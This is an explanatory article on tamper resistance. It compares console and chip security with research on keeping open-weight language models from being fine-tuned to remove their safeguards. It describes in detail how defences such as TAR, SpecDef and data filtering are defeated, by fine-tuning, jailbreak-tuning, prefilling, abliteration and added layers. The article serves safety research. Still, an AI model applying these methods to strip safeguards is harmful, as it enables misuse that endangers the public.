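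Sony may have lost a secret without losing control of the software. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reports an alleged leak of keys that the factory burns into the PlayStation 5's chip. If the leak is real, people can try to decrypt the console's bootloader and study it for mistakes, and Sony can change the keys only in consoles it hasn't yet made. But to run a modified bootloader, they would probably still need either Sony's signature or a flaw in the console's signature check.

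### What cryptographers have proved about tampering

In 2004 Rosario Gennaro and colleagues worked out what a device needs if it is to keep a key safe from someone who can interfere with it. They divided the device into a memory that holds the key and a circuit that uses it. The attacker can change the memory but can't read it, and can read the circuit but can't change it.

Hiding a device's memory isn't enough to protect a key stored there if an attacker can change the memory. Suppose the device signs messages with a 256-bit key, and the attacker can set any bit of it. They set the first bit to 0 and ask the device for a signature. If the signature is valid, the bit was already 0. If it isn't, the bit was 1, and the attacker sets it back before testing the next one. After 256 tests they have the whole key without having read any of the memory.

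Dziembowski and colleagues mention a remedy in which the manufacturer signs the contents of the memory and the circuit checks the signature before using the key. If the check fails, the device has to erase the key, because merely refusing to answer would show an attacker who had set a bit to 0 that the bit had been 1. With erasure, an attacker who sets a bit of a random key to 0 has an even chance of destroying the key, so their chance of learning 20 bits this way is about one in a million.

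Signature checking only works if nobody can alter the circuit that does it, which no console has managed to guarantee. *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) considers an attacker who can also interfere with the circuit. Such an attacker can defeat an ordinary signature check by finding the wire that carries the result and forcing it to read "Correct".

One circuit design spreads the check through the entire circuit, so an attacker can't disable it by forcing a single wire. Every bit travels on a pair of wires, with 01 standing for 0 and 10 standing for 1. If an attacker can only force wires to 0, forcing a wire that already carries 0 changes nothing, but forcing the other wire turns the pair into 00, which isn't a valid value. Every later gate passes the 00 along, and a final stage spreads it to all the outputs and the memory, which erases the secret. The circuit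 also splits each bit into random shares, so the attacker can't know in advance which wire of a pair is safe to force. The chance of never producing a 00 shrinks exponentially as the attacker interferes with more of the circuit.

Ishai and colleagues prove that this protects the secret against any number of faults that force wires to 0. If the attacker can also force wires to 1 or flip them, the proof needs a limit on the number of new faults per clock cycle. Faults can be permanent, so the attacker may eventually have interfered with every wire. In both cases, the attacker cannot change the gates or the layout that connects them.

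The limits on the attacker are necessary because no method can protect every circuit against someone who can read all the wires at once, rewrite the circuit freely, or add a wire from the memory to the output. Ishai and colleagues derive these impossibility results from an earlier proof that no general method can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals no more than its outputs do. Dziembowski and colleagues also note that no method can protect every circuit against free rewriting.

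Both papers are about keeping a secret. Ishai and colleagues accept that an attacker can always change what a circuit does, at least by smashing it, and say that once the attacker has the device "secrecy is the primary relevant concern". They prove that an attacker who interferes with the circuit learns nothing that they couldn't have learned by giving the original circuit inputs and reading its outputs.

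A published model meets neither set of conditions, because its holder can read every weight and rewrite the program that uses them. Erasure is no deterrent either, since the holder can copy the file first. A model might still be hard to fine-tune, because the theorems don't cover how many training steps it takes to change a model's behaviour.

### Signing a weights file

A developer can still sign a model the way Apple signs iBoot. The developer computes the hash of the weights file, signs that hash, and publishes the signature. Someone who downloads the file from another site recomputes the hash and uses the developer's public key to check the signature. If an intruder has swapped the file, the check fails.

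Checking a model for changes is worthwhile because an altered model can be dangerous to its user. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) gives the example of a vision model with a backdoor, which works normally until a small mark on a stop sign makes it report a speed limit sign. The survey covers ways to detect such changes when a hash isn't practical, for instance because the model runs on a cloud company's server and the user can't see the file. In one approach, the model's owner searches for inputs on which the model is almost undecided between two answers, and records the answers it gives. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to change some of these answers, so a user can send the same inputs to the server and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

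All of this assumes a user who wants the original model. Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards has no reason to run the check.

| | Phone with secure boot | Phone that attests to a bank | Signed weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing key | Apple | A protected part of the phone | The developer |
| Where the check runs | Boot ROM | The bank's computers | The holder's computer |
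| How the owner avoids the check | Break the chip | Extract the key, or do without the bank | Don't run it |
| What a failed check costs the owner | A phone that won't start normally | The payment | Nothing |

Someone other than the holder could check the weights. A website that hosts models, or a company that rents out computing power, could refuse any weights without a valid signature. That would inconvenience holders who depend on those services, but others could run 16 gigabytes of weights at home on a single good graphics card.

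The refusal would also block far too many models, because a signature shows that a file has changed but not whether the change was harmful. Hospitals, translators and hobbyists fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and all of their versions would fail the check. So would a model whose weights had been rewritten without changing its behavior. Gao and colleagues describe a more selective check, meant to pass harmless operations such as pruning (deleting weights that matter little) and to fail a model with a backdoor. They note that its settings are hard to choose for different situations.

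Console makers avoid this problem because only the approved machine can open the games their customers want. An Xbox game arrives encrypted, the processor decrypts it, and the copy in working memory is encrypted again under a different key, so an owner can't escape Microsoft's checks by playing the game on another computer. A model's developer could get similar control by releasing the weights encrypted, for protected hardware to unlock after attestation. Birkholz and colleagues list this use of their design as a way for a manufacturer to hide a model from its own customers.

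## Can a model be trained to resist change by someone who holds all its weights?

A published model has no Boot ROM to check it, so any protection against change has to be in the weights. Since at least 2023, researchers have looked for weights that work normally but are hard to retrain. Their methods often slow attackers down, but in independent tests attackers have got past nearly all of them by changing a setting, training for longer, or skipping training altogether.

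### Rehearsing the attack

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks stop working.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning.
2. In the inner loop, the training program copies the weights and plays the attacker, fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps on text about the forbidden subject.
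3. It measures how much of the forbidden ability the copy has recovered.
4. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original weights slightly, in a direction that should make the attack less successful while preserving general ability.
5. It discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack. For dangerous knowledge, the outer loop runs 750 times.

In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

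λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy after the simulated attack, L_TR is high when that copy has recovered the forbidden ability, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_retain is high when the model has lost general ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts.

In step 4, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it computes the correction for the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original. An exact version would have to trace how a tiny change in the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computing.

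The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, as in an earlier method, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack but was low for the rest. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words worked better, and blocked the simulated attack throughout.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR. Without a defence, the model scored 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, while the older unlearning methods in the comparison ended between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced the model's general ability, lowering its score on a broad knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, the model complied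 with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

An average over 26 attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of the model, and against some learning rates (which set the size of each training step) not used in its own training.

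Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked a TAR model at five learning rates. At the lowest, its WMDP-Bio score was still 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% after an average of 66 to 126 steps. An undefended model needed 10 to 30 steps at the same rates, so TAR made the attack roughly three to seven times as long. That is a real gain, but 126 steps of fine-tuning is still very little work.

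### Fifteen defences, four formulas

TAR is one of many such defences. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen and sorts them by aim. Twelve are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and three are meant to make the model useless if an attacker trains it to be harmful.

All fifteen start from an alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. They differ in what they add to it, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce these additions to four templates.

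Six of the defences protect a neighbourhood around the released weights:

L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance to the weights or to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes), Δ is the set of disturbances the defender considers, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. The training program searches for the disturbance that does the most damage and trains the model to behave well despite it. The protection covers only the disturbances in Δ, and an attacker can use others.

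RepNoise, a defence from 2024, tries to remove the material that harmful training would build on:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R(θ; D_h)

L_h is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on them. R pushes the activations on a set of harmful examples, D_h, towards random noise.

TAR and four others look ahead to the attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

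In this formula, R is a penalty on the model after the simulated attack. In TAR, the penalty is high if the attacked model has recovered. A defence called CTRAP uses the same formula for the opposite purpose. It simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with an error message.

The last formula ties harmful learning to damage without simulating an attack:

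L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks. A defence called SEAM works out which way the weights would have to move to improve the harmful answers, and which way to improve the ordinary ones, and trains the model until the two directions point away from each other. Each step towards harm should then make the model worse at everything else. Another, SDD, trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this habit also damages its ability to follow instructions. (The fifteenth defence combines noise in the activations with a simulated attack.)

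These extra terms exist only in the developer's training program. The published file contains the weights that program produced, and the attacker trains them further with their own loss. A trained safeguard therefore only sets the weights the attacker starts from, which the attacker can then change.

### Attacking for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six of the defences to four open-weight chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers. Each run went through the data three times, which took 3,375 steps. They repeated the attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and attacked an undefended copy of each model in the same way.

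StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1 according to how useful it would be for the harmful request. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

A rise of 0.022 barely matters, so the count of 72 out of 72 sounds worse than it is. Comparing the defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so by then the defences offered almost no protection.

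Some runs went differently. The table shows four results at the highest learning rate. Ability is the share of 600 general questions the model answered correctly.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
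| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 at most | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed completely, and the attacker ended up with a better model. CTRAP somewhat reduced the attacked model's ability, but not enough to spoil the result for the attacker. Although VAA wasn't designed as a self-destructing defence, it came closer to that goal on Qwen3, where the attacked model became moderately harmful and lost almost half its ability.

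Only the VAA defence on Zephyr, a 2023 model, kept harmfulness low throughout at every learning rate. But the defence had already cut the model's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, leaving it much less useful.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, used a single set of harmful data, and tested neither TAR nor any defence that works mainly by removing information, so their results may not generalise. But they varied only the attack's learning rate and length, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

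### Looking for the strongest attack

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two were harmless fine-tuning, included to see whether safeguards wear off by accident. Six were malicious fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's activations while it ran. To find stronger attacks, the researchers used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result.

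A result counted only if the attacked model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a hard general knowledge test. Without this limit, the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on that test. It would still have answered harmful requests readily, but probably not very well.

Even with the limit in place, the strongest attack on each of the 21 models raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For 14 of the models, that attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak, wording meant to get around refusal. Plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, with an average of 0.82 against 0.84.

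Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose makers had added a defence. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst case, by 0.12. It also cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, although 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, on three models each, and found that four made almost no difference to malicious attacks on either chat model.

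The defences did better against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the same kind of tuning still left every model with a harmfulness of 0.82 or more. Rehearsal seems to help mainly against attacks about as strong as the ones rehearsed. This could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because it controls how long the training lasts, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up that control.

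Greater size does not seem to protect a model either. In smaller trials with 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

People can also remove safeguards by accident. In the TamperBench tests, harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has been enough to break leading unlearning methods.

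Defences look much stronger in the papers that propose them than in outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Secure elements have had official tests for years, but models had no standard test of tamper resistance until recently, and each team chose the attacks it tested against.

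### Tampering without training

Refusal training leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights, so an attacker who wants to remove refusal usually doesn't have to teach the model anything, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two kinds of tampering that involve no fine-tuning. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, in which it agrees to help, and letting the model continue from there. Abliteration edits the weights to weaken an internal signal that refusal depends on, and takes a small fraction of the computing that fine-tuning needs.

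They used both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without a defence, and counted how often the model gave harmful answers to requests from BeaverTails, a standard set.

| | No tampering | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM makes harmful training backfire, but abliteration involves no training, so it doesn't trigger this defense. TAR held up better, but it's hard to say by how much because the paper reports two different abliteration results for TAR on another set of requests, 33% in one table and 77% in another.

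These figures also assume that the attacker can make many attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. But an attacker who used only the ten that looked most promising on other requests still got, on average, 85% of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues also proposed adding simulated abliteration to the defender's training, which lowered the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

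*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the same weakness in three other models, including one whose developers built safety into its pre-training and one with a self-destructing safeguard. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent releases in the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors and found that the newer models were not uniformly harder to abliterate.

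Attackers have often bypassed the defenses in DRM systems and consoles rather than breaking them. The hackers who broke into the Nintendo Switch exploited a bug in its recovery mode and didn't need to break its signature scheme. Defending a model against fine-tuning likewise protects against only one way of changing it.

Unlearning should in principle resist simple attacks better than refusal training does, because it aims to remove the knowledge those attacks would recover. The fine-tuning results suggest that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data is a separate approach with its own results.

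### The same answers, but harder to train

Most of these defences both change how the model behaves and try to keep it that way. In the paper that re-tested TAR, Rosati and colleagues also built Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), which tries only to prevent change. It leaves the model's answers unchanged and makes further training unstable. Of the defences in this field, it comes closest to protecting only the integrity of the weights.

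SpecDef relies on curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Suppose the loss for a single weight x is ½Lx², which has its minimum at x = 0 and curvature L. One step of training with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηL. If L is 1 and η is 0.1, x shrinks by a tenth at each step, and training works. If L is 10,000 and η stays the same, each step multiplies x by −999, and training diverges.

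The attacker can avoid the explosion by cutting the learning rate η below 0.0002. But η applies to all the weights, so everything else the attacker wants to change moves 500 times more slowly. The attacker also can't keep cutting η, because according to Rosati and colleagues, many language models fail to learn at all when it is below about one in a million.

A standard result in optimisation shows why they chose curvature. For a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only the slope needs about

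k = √(2L · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the published weights, θ* is the weights the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A defender could try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, but pre-training has already put the model close to almost anything an attacker might want. That leaves L.

The defender still has to raise L without changing what the model does. The tiny model described earlier multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Its defender can change the 2 to 20,000 and insert an extra weight of 0.0001 after it, and the model still multiplies by 6. Adding 0.01 to the first weight of the original model changed the multiplier from 6 to 6.03, but adding 0.01 to the extra weight in the new one changes it from 6 to 606.

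SpecDef does this to whole layers. Each layer contains a weight matrix that stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values of each by a factor α, and inserts a new layer that cancels the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least as large as a product that includes the largest singular value of a chosen matrix, so a large enough α guarantees high curvature. The other factors can be small, so SpecDef changes 25 singular values per layer instead of one. The whole procedure took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion parameters.

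SpecDef resisted ordinary fine-tuning better than earlier defences did. Setting α as high as one billion changed the model's scores on four tests of general ability by no more than a point. Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama-3.1-8B model that had been through unlearning and scored 20% on WMDP-Bio. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised its score above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, the model broke down within about 10 steps at all five learning rates, and its score stayed below 20%. All ten earlier defences in the same test failed at one or more learning rates. Three training methods designed to cope with curvature also failed to get past SpecDef once α was high enough.

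Setting α too low can make a model easier to corrupt than the original, because a moderate increase in curvature steepens the slopes without making training collapse. In the test of refusal, an attacker using the lowest learning rate took 293 steps to make the undefended model harmful. With α at 1,000, the attacker took about 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model. All the runs broke down only with α at one million.

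### What it costs to undo SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure, because an attacker who recognises the inserted layers can undo the change by merging them with their neighbours. They also prove that disguising the layers wouldn't help much.

Let n be the number of layers in the network, and let M be the largest singular value in any of them. The theorem is that, for any positive whole number k, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, without changing the model's outputs.

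If M = 10,000 and k = 4, the attacker replaces a layer that stretches its input by a factor of 10,000 with four layers that each stretch it by 10, the fourth root of 10,000. Doing this throughout a network of n layers adds at most 3n layers, so a 32-layer network gains at most 96.

The defender can respond by raising M to 100 million. To get back to 10, the attacker then needs k = 8 and at most 7n extra layers. For each zero the defender adds to M, the attacker needs at most one more layer per original layer. The designer of a film player can make guessing the key hopeless by adding a few bytes to it, but SpecDef's designer can only make the attacker's model somewhat bigger.

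Rosati and colleagues prove, under fairly standard assumptions about how networks behave, that a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. Any defence that raises curvature this way is therefore open to the same attack as SpecDef.

The theorem limits how much each layer stretches its input, but this doesn't quite guarantee that training will work again, because moderate stretches in many layers still multiply together. So Rosati and colleagues tested whether it would. When they had defended a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B with α at one billion, adding three layers was enough to bring the WMDP-Bio score above 60% in 30 steps. Undoing the defence on every layer of SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, with α at ten million, raised the attacker's memory use from 1.63 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

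Making each step take less than three times as long is not much of an obstacle when the attack runs on a graphics card that many people have at home. A bigger model would need more memory, and attackers have to know that the attack exists and how to carry it out, which rules some of them out. In the terms that Anderson and Kuhn used for chips, SpecDef might stop some clever outsiders but not a funded organisation. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction between *safety*, where nobody is trying to break the model, and *security*, where somebody is. They recommend their method only for safety, for example to stop a company from accidentally removing a model's refusal behaviour while adapting it to the company's documents.

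### Blocking only the harmful training

SpecDef would also prevent that company from adapting the model at all. Like a signature check on the weights, it blocks harmless changes along with harmful ones.

The same group took up this problem in July 2026 in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. "Distribution-specific" means that the developer raises the curvature for only one kind of training data. In October, Rosati and colleagues said the guarantees in both their curvature papers hold under specified assumptions about the attack. By the February paper's reasoning, any defence that relies on slowing down harmful training is vulnerable to the added-layers attack, so a selective version would interfere less with honest users' training without being much more secure.

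The October paper also leaves open whether SpecDef works against training methods whose steps don't depend on how the weights are written down. SpecDef changes only how the weights are written down, so it might not affect an attacker who has a practical method of that kind.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combine curvature with plateaus, where the loss is so nearly flat that an attacker's training program gets little indication of how to adjust the weights. They say earlier curvature methods needed too much computation for large models because they had to estimate the curvature directly. SpecDef avoids that computation by working on the weight matrices. They report a robust defence that leaves the model largely useful and still trainable for other purposes.

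Rosati and colleagues argued in February that simply flattening the loss into a plateau is unlikely to work, because flat ground lets the attacker take bigger steps without making training unstable, although they thought a subtler version might help. Zloczower and colleagues describe how such a defence could fail slowly, with an attack making little progress until it reaches a steeper slope where the harmful loss falls. Nguyen and colleagues did vary the attacker's training settings, but so did TAR's designers, and it took outside testers to find the settings that mattered.

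*DETER* (2026) suppressed a subject during the last 40% of pre-training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and measured how much medical text an attacker would need to restore the ability. Stronger suppression at first increased the amount needed, with little loss of general performance. Past a certain point, general performance kept falling while recovery hardly got any harder. But larger models had a better trade-off and could reach higher maximum resistance. Since the models that worry people most are large, this is one of the more encouraging results in the field, although it covers recovery by only one kind of fine-tuning and provides little evidence about attackers who search for a better one.

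## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out turn the problem back into secrecy?

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge, whereas data filtering removes the dangerous texts before pre-training, so the model is never trained on them. Someone who has the weights then seems to be in the same position as someone with an encrypted film and no key, because the developer has kept back something that isn't in the file.

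Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

But a film key is a random number, so nothing else a person knows helps them guess it, whereas dangerous virology overlaps with the ordinary biology that the developer wants the model to learn. Scientists have also published much of that virology, so anyone who has the model's weights can collect the publications and train the model on them. Filtering therefore protects a model only if the missing texts are hard to get or the model is slow to learn from them.

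### Hiding knowledge and never storing it

An unlearned model may still contain a fact that it no longer outputs, while a model trained on filtered data never learned it. Both fail to answer questions about the fact, so the difference appears only when someone modifies the models.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can help show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it. A model that never learned about viruses can't learn about them from articles on football, but one that only stopped talking about them might start again. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content in this way, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally wouldn't. *Deep Ignorance* reports the same contrast after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful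 examples, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on tests of biological-threat knowledge didn't change.

Researchers have also looked for where unlearned knowledge survives. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same input before and after unlearning. The activations were almost identical in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only towards the output, which suggests that the model still processes the subject much as before. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasing something from a small network often left the weights close to their old values. Later training on unrelated material moved the weights along the same line as the erasure had, so it was probably undoing the erasure rather than moving them at random.

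A filtered model has no earlier state to go back to, but it can still infer what was left out. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can often reconstruct an unlearned fact by reasoning from related facts. The paper's remedy is to find those supporting facts and unlearn enough of them that the model can no longer deduce the original. A developer who filters would likewise have to remove enough supporting facts from the training texts, and in biology most of those facts are ordinary science.

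*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model learns about a removed subject from related material. The researchers trained models on the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of on text, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some models trained on all the data, and others on data with every sequence labelled as viral removed. Between the smallest and largest size, the unfiltered models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale. The filtered models' predictions improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved equally.

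### Filtering out biology

Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers had mostly tested this kind of filtering on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without a three-step filter.

1. A large language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. These terms make up a blocklist.
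2. A program searches every training document for the terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass at this point.
3. A small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and discards those it rates as too close to the dangerous subjects.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, so the extra computation isn't much of an objection. The team attacked the strong-filter model hardest. Its filtering skipped the third step and removed every document with two or more blocked terms, which was about one in twelve pre-training documents, many of them harmless. The filtered and unfiltered models each trained on 550 billion tokens, so they differ in the content of their training data but not the amount.

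The team also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also selected a second, overlapping set of 1,076 questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second set, and the team saw no loss of general knowledge.

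For the attack, they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the scientific text that the filter was designed to remove. In two runs they trained all the weights, and in the other two only a small added set. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as those with the best post-training defences. However, all four runs used the same learning rate, and the choice of learning rate has often determined how well a defence appears to work.

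### What the filter didn't stop

The filter took knowledge out of the weights, but the model could still use information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on each question with and without its abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Models that also had circuit breaking often answered wrongly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the team fine-tuned a model and then supplied the abstract, every defence they had tried failed.

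*Deep Ignorance* points out, as some reassurance, that a person who can find the right text could read it without any model. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, so a model that knows a field may also be better than one that doesn't at finding and using its literature. They knew of no tests of this in large models. If it's true, filtering would still make a model with a search tool less dangerous, because the model would search like a novice.

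Filtering also works much better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained without toxic text haven't consistently resisted tampering better than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, while a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. Even for scientific knowledge, the details of the filter seem to matter. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective when other researchers applied it to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

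The team also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors in them and mixed the results into the last phase of pre-training. This didn't improve on filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The false documents couldn't have taught the models correct biology, so the team suspect they made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. A rising WMDP-Bio score may therefore reflect better test-taking as well as more knowledge.

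### The retest

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues put the strong-filter model through the same test as TAR and counted the fine-tuning steps it took to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. The model started at 41%. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps.

The relevant figure is 126, far below 10,000. The rate that defeated the filter was only one and a half times the rate *Deep Ignorance* used. The tests also differed in other ways. In particular, *Deep Ignorance* based its figure on scores from its harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the original result was 80 times too high.

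The filtered model still did better than the nine other earlier defences in the comparison, which took only 20 to 70 steps to undo at these two rates. But those defences protected a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Rosati and colleagues don't list a recovery time for the unfiltered version, so the filtered model may have lasted longer partly because it is weaker and learns everything more slowly.

### Why zero information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

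In October Rosati and colleagues asked whether a developer could use a model's missing knowledge to guarantee a minimum number of fine-tuning steps. The developer would measure how much information the released model contains about the harmful task, then use a formula to convert that measurement into the minimum.

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when the two are independent. If a question has two equally likely answers, and the mutual information between the right answer and what the model computes is zero, nobody can beat a coin toss by studying what the model computes, whatever method they use. Similarly, filtering can ensure that the weights contain no information about a harmful data set, provided the developer removes that data set completely and the remaining data is independent of it.

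A model with one weight, a, is enough to prove that no such formula can work. The question x is either −1 or +1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs zero for every question and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)². Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

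Any formula that converts zero information into a minimum number of steps has to hold for this model, so it can't guarantee more than one step. That guarantee is worthless, because every model that doesn't already do the task needs at least one. Filtering could produce a model like this if the developer added a separate weight for useful work and trained only that weight, on safe data. An attacker would still need just one step, even though the model had never been trained on the harmful data.

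A second model, with output a·b·x, shows what the formula misses. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its slope is b(ab − 1) with respect to weight a and a(ab − 1) with respect to weight b.

| Released weights (a, b) | Output | Slope for a | Slope for b | After one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 1), which outputs x |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0), which still outputs 0 |

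Both models output zero and contain no information about the answer, but the one with b = 1 learns the task in a single step because a small change to a changes its output. The one with b = 0 never learns it because changing a has no effect on the output, leaving training no gradient to follow. In a language model, b would correspond to everything the model has learned about neighbouring subjects, which a developer wants to keep.

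The (0, 0) model is safe only from an attacker who does nothing but train it. An attacker who first set both weights to 0.01 and then trained with steps of size 0.1 would get within a tenth of the right output in about 60 steps.

Rosati and colleagues built a similar case on top of a real language model with 160 million parameters. They trained a few extra layers to sort news stories into four topics, then set one of those layers to zero, so that the output was the same for every story. Retraining that layer typically brought accuracy above 70% after a single update. The other added layers had already learned the task, so this looks more like hidden knowledge than knowledge the model never had. Still, it shows that a completely uninformative output can be very easy to repair.

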